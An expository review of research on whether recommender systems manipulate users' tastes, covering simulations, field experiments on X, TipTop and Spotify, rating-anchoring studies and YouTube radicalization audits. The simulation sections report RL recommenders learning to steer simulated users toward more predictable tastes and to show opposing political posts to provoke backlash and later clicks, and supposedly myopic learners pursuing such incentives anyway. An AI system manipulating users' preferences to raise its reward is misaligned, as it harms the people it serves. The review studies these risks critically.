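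At each step the recommender offers a slate, which is a mix of items in chosen proportions, and the user has to pick one:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u · x)

The number β sets how consistently users follow their preferences. Suppose half the slate is worth 1 to the user and half is worth 0. The user picks the better kind 73% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 4. The same slate therefore earns the recommender 0.98 from the more predictable user and 0.73 from the less predictable one, which is the gain that Russell's predictability claim requires.

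The simulated users' preferences also change. Users expect future slates to resemble the current one, but with even more of whatever was most common in it. If 60% of a slate is one kind of content, they expect 77% of the next slate to be that kind. They then tend to adopt preferences that would make the expected feed more enjoyable, though they give a weight of 0.9 to their current preferences and 0.1 to those they would have after changing. The team adapted this rule from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. For example, someone whose only nearby cinema shows westerns might come to like westerns.

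Finally, the researchers made some tastes more predictable than others. β has a peak of 1 at 80° on the circle and a peak of 4 at 270°. All users start near 130°.

When the recommender chose slates at random, preferences stayed fairly spread out but mostly drifted to the nearer peak. A recommender trained with RL drove users to the farther peak, where they are most predictable, and concentrated them there. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but much less. The scores below are totals per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated users:

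| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, judged by initial preferences | Same items, judged by preferences under a random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

RL got 31% more engagement than the myopic recommender, but from items that users would have found worthless at the start. For the penalized versions, the researchers added the two middle columns to the training reward, with equal weight. Penalized RL kept users much closer to where they began. It also scored highest on the sum, but this mainly confirms that the training worked, since it was trained to maximize that sum. Its engagement was 30% lower than unpenalized RL's, and lower even than the myopic recommender's. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight,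 but a company whose engineers publish a gain of 0.85% would disagree.

The team acknowledges choosing a set-up in which RL would act on its incentive to manipulate. The result therefore shows that RL can find and exploit tastes that make people more predictable, if such tastes exist and a feed can move people towards them. This is still informative, because the recommender worked only from slates and choices, without being given the location of the predictable regions. But the simulation can't show whether real tastes have such regions. It also leaves Russell's further premise about extremists untested, because nothing in it makes 270° a politically extreme position.

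Some accounts give the study's findings without mentioning that they came from simulations. An undated article by CITRIS, a University of California research centre, reports that the study found that some recommender systems try to manipulate users' "preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state". The study simulated both the recommenders and the users, and it did not model users' moods.

### Estimating preferences from clicks

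A real platform could not fill in the table above, because it does not know its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore tested whether a neural network could infer them from behaviour. They trained a transformer on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and the choice rule uses that estimate to predict their next choice. Errors in these predictions are used to correct the estimates, so the network can learn about preferences it never observes. Researchers can then use the network to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

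The network estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of the simulation. It was less reliable for the recommender that mattered most, the unpenalized RL system. It estimated that system's sum at 8.91, when the true sum was 6.33, and the value of its items, judged by users' initial preferences, at 1.28 instead of −0.08. It still ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. A company could use such a model to compare recommenders, but it might underestimate how much the worst one changes people.

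The method also needs the choice rule, an assumption about how people choose. Without it, the network cannot infer which preferences produced the clicks, because different preferences can produce the same ones. With real users, a company could check the predicted clicks but not the estimated preferences.

### Polarizing users to win later clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave the recommender a way to change users' political opinions. They define "user tampering" as a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions as part of a strategy to maximize long-term engagement. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if it would make a different recommendation had it been trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. This is close to the counterfactual test that reallyeli proposed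 on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Their simulated recommender shows each of five users 30 political posts, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on posts from their own side. The researchers based this backlash on a 2018 experiment with Twitter users. They capped the chance of a click at 0.75.

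The RL system learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side a user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side and gained the extra clicks. It did the same to users who were not in its training data. It showed centrists, whose clicks it could not influence, the posts they liked. This contrast is good evidence that the system was exploiting the backlash and had not just learned an arbitrary pattern.

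How much the strategy pays depends on the size of the backlash. Suppose each opposing post raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a fixed percentage. These percentages are invented:

| Increase per opposing post | Best number of opposing posts to start with | Expected clicks in 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 12.0 |
| 3% | 4 | 12.1 |
| 5% | 12 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 7 | 18.0 |

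At 2%, the best policy is to leave the user alone. If opposing posts cause no backlash in real people, showing them only loses clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude recommender that picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then used only the one that had done best. It performed about as well as the RL system. They find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that, in this simulation, a company could have avoided the manipulation with little loss in performance.

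In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, which builds on this work, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. This danger differs from Russell's because it requires a person who wants to change users' opinions. Sparr writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

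### When a myopic recommender is not myopic

Both of those simulations trained recommenders to plan ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how an obvious safeguard, rewarding only the immediate response, can fail. They note that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method does not lead the system to act on it.

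They built very simple tests for this. In one, a learner repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward now but lowers the next step's reward by 1. Cooperating is like showing a user an item that gets one fewer click today but leads to more clicks later. A myopic learner should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

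The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but large populations often ended up cooperating, because learners that had given up immediate reward for later reward were doing well when the worst were replaced. Companies select in a similar way when they launch the winner of a long A/B test.

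Q-learning, a standard algorithm, failed even without this selection. The researchers set its discount factor to zero so that it would ignore the future, but in three of five runs it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated just before, so its cooperative moves tend to coincide with good rewards, and the algorithm attributed those rewards to the current move instead of the previous one. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

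Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article to one type of user always makes that type more interested in its topic, and users return more often if they like what they see and less often if they don't. Users' interests and the mix of users therefore change with or without population-based training. With it, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, population-based training increased these changes only when accuracy was above 60%.

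This simulation shows that a platform's users can become more predictable without anyone's preferences changing, because the unpredictable users leave. A company whose users' clicks have become easier to predict would have to rule out such departures before concluding that it had changed people's preferences.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own investments. This worked well in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

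### Narrowing without an incentive

Tastes can also narrow when no part of the system benefits from it. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) gave simulated users a level of interest in each item. For self-reinforcing items, interest rises a little after a click and falls a little when the user ignores a recommendation. The researchers called a user's interests "degenerate" if those interests move arbitrarily far from where they began, and proved that this happens under mild conditions, roughly that interest tends to grow above some threshold and shrink below it.

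In their simulation, a recommender that knew users' current interests exactly and always showed the top five items narrowed those interests faster than recommenders that had to learn by trial and error. A recommender designed to maximize long-term engagement narrowed them fastest. Random recommendations were the slowest, but even these eventually led to degenerate interests, so the choice of recommender in this model affected only how fast interests narrowed.

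The only reliable remedy Jiang and colleagues identify is to limit how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new items. A video platform has plenty of new videos, but an "item" in their model can also be a whole category. If the runaway interest is in conspiracy theories, new videos about them will not help.

The simulated click rates are a weak point. Under the simulation's rule, interest in a self-reinforcing item grows on average only if the user clicks on it more than half the time. On most real platforms, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts, so the same rule would make them lose interest in nearly everything. A realistic version would have to make clicking on a post affect interest much more than scrolling past one.

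Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule in which people move towards what they like and away from what they dislike:

new preference ∝ p + η (p · q) q

Here p is the user's preference, q is the recommended item, and η sets how quickly that preference changes. After each step, p is scaled back to length 1. If η is 0.1 and a user's preference starts 60° away from an item, they value the item at 0.5 at first, 0.83 after 10 showings, and 0.97 after 20.

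Under this rule, maximizing engagement is almost trivial, because the recommender can pick any item the user mildly likes and repeat it until they love it. If it picks the closest match for each user, everyone near a popular item ends up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse" and distinguish it from polarization, since users may converge on many different items instead of splitting into two hostile groups. They also cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push preferences away from the repeated item.

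These models complicate the case for blaming long-term optimization. If real people behave like the simulated users, making every recommender myopic would slow the narrowing of tastes but not prevent it.

### What would count as leaving users alone?

If even random recommendations change people, it is hard to define how a harmless recommender would behave. Carroll and colleagues propose a list of "safe shifts", meaning changes in preference that a designer is willing to trust. They measure how far a recommender departs from them by valuing the items each user chose in two ways:

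distance = Σ (x · u under this recommender − x · u under the safe shift)

Suppose someone picks ten videos that they now value at 0.9 each but would have valued at 0.1 each under the safe shift. The distance is 8. A large distance is meant as a reason to investigate, since the list of safe shifts will always leave out some harmless ones.

One possible definition of a safe shift is no change from the user's initial preferences. This is simple, but it penalizes a recommender for introducing someone to jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on their own while the recommender keeps relying on an outdated picture of them. Krueger and colleagues add that people's preferences can change because of good arguments or evidence, and that nobody should want to prevent this. They would rather remove a recommender's incentive to change people than give it an incentive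 to keep them the same, which is what the penalty in the table above does.

The other candidate is the "natural" shift, which is ideally how a user's preferences would develop if they could see and absorb all available content and had full control over the process. Nobody can observe such a user, so the team substitutes a feed of random items. But in their simulation, the random feed itself moved most users towards one of the two predictable regions. On a real platform, a random sample of posts would also reflect what creators have learned to post for the existing ranking.

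Another problem is that people who have used a feed for ten years no longer have the preferences they started with, so a platform that measures change from today's preferences accepts whatever changes have already happened. Carroll and colleagues describe a way to estimate what users' preferences would be if they had used a different recommender from the start, but nobody could check the estimate for real people.

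Dean and Morgenstern make stable preferences the goal. Showing a user only the item that best matches their preferences fails, because it gradually pulls them towards that item. Under suitable conditions, a carefully weighted random mix works because the items' pulls balance. A company could use the same mathematics to steer users towards different preferences of its choosing, provided the available items are varied enough.

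### A model tested on people

All the models so far assume that people's tastes change. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) keeps tastes fixed and tests both the assumptions and the predictions of its model on human participants.

In their model, users arrive one at a time and see ten news articles about the same event, from sources ranging from extreme left to extreme right. Each user clicks on one article and may then "highlight" it by saying they would like or share it. A click gives the article one point and a highlight gives it η more, and articles with more points move up the list. Another parameter, λ, sets the degree of personalization. When λ is 0, all users share one ranking. When it is 1, there are separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing users.

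The first experiment measured how people behave when articles appear in random order. Among 432 Americans, moving an article up one place made a click 1.09 times as likely, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth. People preferred articles from their own side. Those at the extremes highlighted about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

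With these figures, the simulation predicted that more personalization and a larger reward for highlights would both lead people to click on more extreme articles. In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed in response to earlier participants. Half of the rankings were neutral, with λ and η at 0. The other half had full personalization, and a highlighted article earned 101 points.

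Under the personalized rankings, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, mostly in place of centrist ones. For right-wing participants, extreme-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Clicks became more extreme on all four topics, though the change was not significant for climate change. The gap between what the left and the right read widened on every topic except gender. Across the eight combinations of topic and ranking, the simulated and measured results correlated at 0.88.

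That is much better validation than the other models have, but each combination had only three independent rankings, too few for a significance test that treats each ranking as one observation. The reward for highlights was also extreme; Facebook's 2018 formula gave a significant comment 30 times the points of a like. The second experiment changed personalization and the reward together, so only the simulation separates their effects.

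Each participant saw only one list per topic, so the ranking could not change anyone's tastes over time. People with extreme views were more active, which moved extreme articles up the list, and others on their side then clicked on articles near the top. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured clicks, not opinions. Their result supports the simpler explanation from the 2021 debate, that a feed can become more extreme even when the system gains nothing from changing its users.

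### Language models as users

Researchers now also use language models to simulate users. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which the models interact through written posts and researchers compare recommendation algorithms. These simulations don't have to represent each person as an angle on a circle. They still depend on a rule for how people change, but that rule comes from the language model's training and the researchers' prompts, which makes it harder to inspect than a formula.

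Validation of simulated users has mostly concerned behaviour other than preference change. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users with past ratings of films, books and games, with human judgements, and with real A/B tests of food recommendations. These are serious checks on whether simulated users choose as people do, but they don't test whether their tastes change as people's do. The paper lists "persistent preference evolution" among additional components. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a simulated version of the Chinese social network Weibo to examine how the amount of information, other users' behaviour and visible like counts affect engagement.

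*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) tested two simulators, Agent4Rec and SimUSER, which assign each artificial user a level of activity. It found that satisfaction depended more on this assigned level than on the quality of the recommendations. Users with high activity kept browsing through pages of poor recommendations and reported more satisfaction. In Agent4Rec, those with low activity often left while there were still items they should have liked. A researcher studying manipulation who saw such users become keener on a feed could not safely conclude that the feed had changed their preferences.

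Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed this field critically in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and the title of the 2026 journal version calls validation "the central challenge". *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should check how robust their results are before drawing conclusions about society. Simulations of preference manipulation still lack a comparison with real people's choices, recorded before and after they used randomly assigned feeds. Without that comparison, a language model that becomes more extreme may only be repeating familiar stories about radicalization from its training data.

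### What researchers would have to measure

Simulations are most useful for showing that a strategy is possible or that a safeguard can fail. If myopic training is unreliable in a game with two moves, a company shouldn't rely on it in a system with a billion users without testing it. A safeguard's success in a simulation is much weaker evidence than its failure, because real users may change in ways the simulation's designers left out.

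To learn how often manipulation would pay in practice, researchers would need to replace the assumptions with measurements:

| Quantity | What the simulations assume | How to measure it in people |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of seeing an item on later choices | A fixed rule for every user | Randomly vary what people see, then offer everyone the same menu |
| Direction of the effect | Attraction to liked items, or backlash against opposing ones | Include liked, disliked and repetitive items in the same experiment |
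| How long it lasts | Nothing outside the feed pulls people back | Offer the menu again weeks later |
| Predictability of different tastes | β of 4 in one region and 1 in another | Compare how well one model predicts the clicks of people with different tastes |
| Who leaves | Nobody in most of them, though users can leave in those by Krueger and colleagues and by Sparr | Count departures under each feed |

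In the invented backlash example, if the change lasts for 1,000 posts, showing one opposing post first increases total clicks as long as it raises later clicks on the user's own side by more than 0.075%. An experiment would need about 43 million observations in each group to detect an effect that small. The combined effect of many posts would be easier to detect. If the effects compound, 100 opposing posts would raise the click rate from 40% to about 43%, which an experiment could detect with about 4,000 people in each group.

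Predictability is easier to measure, because companies already have click data. A platform could train a model on equal amounts of data from political extremists, moderates and cricket fans, then compare how accurately it predicts each group's next click. The amounts should be equal because heavy users leave longer histories, which alone makes them easier to predict. If extremists were no more predictable than the others, making users more extreme would not help a recommender predict their clicks.

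## Have recommenders changed people's tastes and opinions?

In simulations, users' tastes change according to a rule that researchers wrote, so the claim that recommenders change tastes has to be tested on real people. The best evidence would be that people whose feeds were altered still choose differently from others after their feeds return to normal, even when everyone has the same options, and that new information doesn't fully explain the difference. Changes in opinion are harder to separate from the effects of new information, so the main test for them is whether they outlast the feed that caused them.

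### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best evidence that a deployed feed changes opinions comes from X. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to keep to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed surveys before and after.

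X let users choose their feed, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithm. Of these, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 stayed where they were. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithm and 626 stayed. Chance decided who switched. The effects below are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are significant at the 5% level:

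| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Finds investigations of Trump unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

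The effect on all opinions together was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which on a bell curve would move someone from the middle of the group past about 5% of its members. People who switched to the algorithm were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed chronological. These effects are small to moderate, but they came from changing one setting for seven weeks. The change affected people's views of current events but not their party loyalties or their feelings about the other side.

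The researchers compared the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithm showed posts by news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts by political activists 27% more often. It showed 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Ranking by engagement could produce this mix, but so could a deliberate choice by the company, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

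### Why switching off changed nothing

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back to the left, although that might be expected if the algorithm moves them to the right. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the sample was three times as large and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12 SD.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting effect on whom people follow. Participants who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks on the algorithm, conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in these participants' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had kept a chronological feed throughout. This lasting effect could help explain why a 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes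 when it replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from few people. The researchers had data on followed accounts for 270 of the participants who switched to the algorithm. About 12% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of about ten people.

The experiment also did not test whether the new opinions lasted after people stopped using the algorithm. The researchers surveyed participants at the end of the seven weeks, when those assigned to the algorithm were still using it. The evidence for persistence comes from a different group, people who had been using the algorithm before the experiment and whose opinions stayed the same after it was turned off. This could mean that the algorithm had changed their opinions permanently or that it had never changed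 them.

The second possibility is realistic because the groups already differed. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen to switch. They were older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have contributed to it. The effects also seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

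We also cannot tell whether participants came to want different things or only heard different claims. A feed with less news and more activism gives people different information about Ukraine, and nobody gave both groups the same facts before the final survey. Following a new account does not necessarily mean that someone's tastes changed either, because the algorithm may have introduced people to activists they would always have liked.

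### Random posts for two million people

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, removed personalization on a much larger scale. The experiment ran on TipTop, the paper's pseudonym for a TikTok-like Indian app with about 200 million users. From February 2023 until the end of the year, the app showed random posts to 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept their personalized feeds. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms and conditions but did not know about this one. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

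TipTop normally matches posts to users by comparing lists of numbers, as X does for posts by strangers. To randomize the treated users' recommendations, engineers replaced each user's list with random numbers close to the average user's. People with unusual tastes therefore got something like an average feed.

Kalra concentrated on toxic posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts now saw 49% fewer. Those who had seen the fewest saw about 13 in the first month instead of 10. On average, the first month's results were:

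| Measure | Change with random posts |
|---|---|
| Time on the app | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Toxic shares per toxic post viewed | +18% |

People shared fewer toxic posts, but the number they shared fell by less than the number they saw. Someone who likes to send a few such posts to a WhatsApp group each week, and can still find enough of them, would behave this way. Users who saw more toxic posts than before did not share more. In *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, a summary of a talk at Oxford, Kalra (2026) says toxic views fell mainly because people with a strong interest in such posts used the app less. In the survey, these people also reported spending more time on other platforms.

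Kalra concludes that users' behaviour depends mostly on tastes they already have, and estimates how much with a model:

toxic share of what a user shares = (toxic share of feed)^θ × (user's taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

θ measures how much the feed influences what people share, from 0 (they follow only their own taste) to 1 (they copy the feed). Kalra estimates it at 0.16. If a user's taste and feed are both 8% toxic and the feed drops to 4%, the toxic part of what they share drops only to about 7.2%.

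This estimate cannot show that tastes are fixed, because the model assumes they are. Kalra infers each user's taste from what they shared before the experiment, when the personalized feed could already have influenced that taste. If the feed had led someone to enjoy attacks on Muslims, the model would treat that person as having liked them from the start.

The survey is a better test. Kalra's team telephoned users from January 2024, after the treated group had been shown random posts for almost 11 months. In a sample of more than 8,000 people, the two groups' political attitudes were indistinguishable, and the survey was large enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points. The experiment was long by the standards of this field, and its result counts against the idea that people need continued exposure to a personalized feed to maintain their opinions.

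But active users with the normal feed spent only about seven hours a month on TipTop, or less than 15 minutes a day, mostly on greetings and devotional posts. Politics was the least popular category. The survey could also have missed an effect as large as some of those on X, where switching to the algorithm made people 4.7 points more likely to share Republican priorities.

Removing personalization thus had little effect on opinions on either platform. This is better evidence on whether a feed's influence is easy to undo than on whether the feed influenced people at all. To measure how personalization initially affects opinions, a platform would have to assign people to different feeds when they join and follow them for a year or more.

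### Does personalization narrow what people choose?

Spotify ran an experiment of roughly this kind for two weeks in spring 2019. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying users who had never played a podcast on the app. A shelf near the top of the home screen offered each of them ten podcasts. About half got podcasts that a model had picked mainly based on their music history. The rest got those most popular with people of their own age, gender and country.

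Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.9%. It also reduced the diversity of the average user's podcasts by about 11.5%, although users became less like one another. Holtz and colleagues measured a user's diversity by Shannon entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the proportion of the user's streams in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens equally to four categories has an entropy of 2, and the best guess at their next category is right 25% of the time. If comedy makes up 70% of their listening and the other three categories 10% each, the entropy is 1.36, and guessing "comedy" is right 70% of the time. Lower entropy makes a simple guess more accurate, so studies of diversity come closest to testing the predictability claim.

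On this measure, the personalized group became somewhat easier to predict. But when the experiment ended, users quickly went back to listening as they would have without it, so their tastes had apparently not narrowed. Personalization may also have affected listening in parts of the app that the experiment left alone, but that is weak evidence of a new taste, because a person who finds a podcast on the shelf can return to it through search.

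Other studies differ on the direction of the effect. Holtz and colleagues describe a field experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalization narrowed what individuals consumed, including in sections of a website that were not personalized. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a recommender left the diversity of what each person consumed unchanged or slightly higher. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the results may depend on the algorithm, the setting and the measure of diversity.

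Spotify's observational data are consistent with recommendations narrowing what people listen to, but don't prove it. Anderson and colleagues found that people's own choices were more diverse than the algorithm's, and that listeners whose habits broadened did so by relying less on recommendations. This may be because people who want variety search for it themselves. The same research found that listeners with diverse habits were more likely to stay and to become paying subscribers. If diverse listening helps cause that loyalty, Spotify could lose users and subscribers by making listeners easier to predict.

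Recommendations can also narrow while tastes stay the same. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that once a system learns that someone prefers one item to another, it recommends the preferred item more often, so that item makes up more and more of the user's history. The paper also cites a 2014 study in which film recommendations narrowed over time, yet the people who followed them had a good experience. Viewing records can't show whether people still wanted the films they were no longer offered.

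### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Other research comes closer to showing people becoming more predictable, though only in the ratings they give. Some recommenders display a predicted rating, such as 4.5 stars, before the user gives their own. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, found that people's ratings shift towards the prediction, an effect called anchoring.

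An earlier workshop paper, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues' *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, gives the details. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Most of them also saw a made-up prediction:

| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating if it was 4.5 | Average rating if it was 1.5 |
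|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 3.48 | 2.78 |
| After watching | 3.43 | 2.88 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages" | 3.08 | 2.83 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22. The gap in the first row is 0.71 SD, which is large compared with any effect in the X experiment. The gap in the last row is not statistically significant, so people seem to have relied on the prediction only when they trusted the system.

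In the second experiment, a real recommender made the predictions and the researchers raised or lowered them by 1.5 points. The difference between the raised and lowered groups was 0.53 SD. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point the researchers added to or subtracted from the prediction.

The prediction influenced people's ratings just as much when they saw it after the episode, when it was too late to affect how much they laughed. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the anchor probably operates while people are deciding on an answer. In a later paper, *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, they found that showing predictions as graphics instead of numbers weakened the effect but did not remove it. Part of the effect arose because the prediction and the answer used similar scales.

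Recommendations influence more than star ratings. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, a talk summary from a Dutch management research institute, reports that displayed recommendations also changed how much people were willing to pay. None of these results show a lasting change. In the TV experiments, people rated the episode right after watching it, and the researchers did not ask them again a month later.

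Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would have rated a joke 3 and the system predicts 4. At the rate found in the third experiment, seeing the prediction raises the person's rating to 3.35, and the error shrinks from 1 to 0.65. The system has learned nothing about the person's taste, but its accuracy figures improve, and the inflated rating becomes training data. This is a small, real example of a system gaining accuracy by influencing the people it predicts. Anchoring can't explain much about social media, because feeds don't tell users how likely they are to click.

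### Has anyone measured users becoming easier to predict?

No published study seems to measure whether a deployed recommender makes its users' choices easier to predict. The entropy studies come closest, but entropy ignores the order of choices. Someone who watches football and cooking on alternate days has higher entropy than someone who watches only football, yet both are perfectly predictable.

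*Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) reports "only a tiny amount" of existing work on the predictability of recommender systems. It cites a study of electronic purchases in which people's visits to shops were less predictable in the short run than in the long run. A platform's predictions may therefore improve over the years only because it has longer records of its users.

A proper test would need a comparison group. A platform could randomly assign new users to one of three feeds for a year: random posts, a myopic ranking, or a ranking trained to maximize engagement over several months. Each user would make 40 choices before the year and 40 after it, each from a menu of ten items. All three groups would get the same menus.

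The details of the menus matter:

- People would have to pick something. On most platforms, a model that always predicts "no engagement" is right 99% of the time, so a user who never clicks would look very predictable.
- The items would be new and come from creators the user has not seen before. Otherwise, the test could mistake familiarity with a channel for a change in taste.
- The items would appear in random order and without predicted ratings, because people favour the top of a list and are influenced by predictions.

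Researchers would then train a new model on 30 of each person's choices and count how often it correctly predicts the other 10. They could not use the platform's own model, because it would have more data on whichever group used the app most. The result might depend on the type of model, so they could add a measure such as the one proposed in *Measuring the Predictability of Recommender Systems using Structural Complexity Metrics* (Abeliuk and Campos, 2024). It estimates how predictable a whole set of choices is by changing the data slightly and checking how much the underlying patterns change. In tests on real datasets, it correlated with how well leading recommendation algorithms performed.

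Choices made before the experiment would show whether a group had become more predictable only because its least predictable members quit. Finally, everyone would get the same feed for two months and then choose from new menus, to test whether any difference lasts.

| Result at the end of the year | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| All three groups choose alike | A year of ranking did not measurably change tastes |
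| Groups choose differently but are equally predictable | Ranking changes tastes, but the predictability claim is wrong |
| Both ranked groups are more predictable than the random group, to the same degree | Ranking makes people more predictable as a by-product |
| The long-term ranking makes people the most predictable | Russell's mechanism may be at work |

Even the last result would leave some doubt, because a ranking algorithm that plans ahead might make users more predictable without getting more clicks as a result. Researchers would also have to check whether the users who became more predictable later clicked more.

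If the model correctly predicts 30% of choices in one group and 31% in the other, the test could detect the difference with about 34,000 people in each group, even with only one test choice per person. Kalra's treated group was larger, with 63,041 active users. Only a platform could run the full version, since outsiders cannot put people on a long-term ranking. But independent researchers could add the menus to an experiment like the one on X to find out whether seven weeks of X's algorithm make people easier to predict.

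## Do recommendations lead people towards extreme content?

Russell's argument implies that if people with extreme views are the easiest to predict, a recommender that gains from predictable users should push people towards the extremes. Outsiders can check part of this without a platform's help, and they have studied YouTube the most. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

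Critics of YouTube have described filter bubbles and rabbit holes. In a filter bubble, the recommender keeps offering videos like those the viewer has already watched. In a rabbit hole, the videos also get more extreme as the viewer watches more, which is what Russell's argument predicts.

### The first audits

For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels. They divided the channels into ordinary media channels and three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirted with white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, and the "Alt-right" promoted them.

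The team followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder communities. Of those they could still track in 2018, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with 5% or less of people who had commented only on media channels. Roughly 40% of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the milder communities. Many people had evidently moved towards the Alt-right, but the method can only detect movement in that direction because it starts with people who had not yet commented on Alt-right videos.

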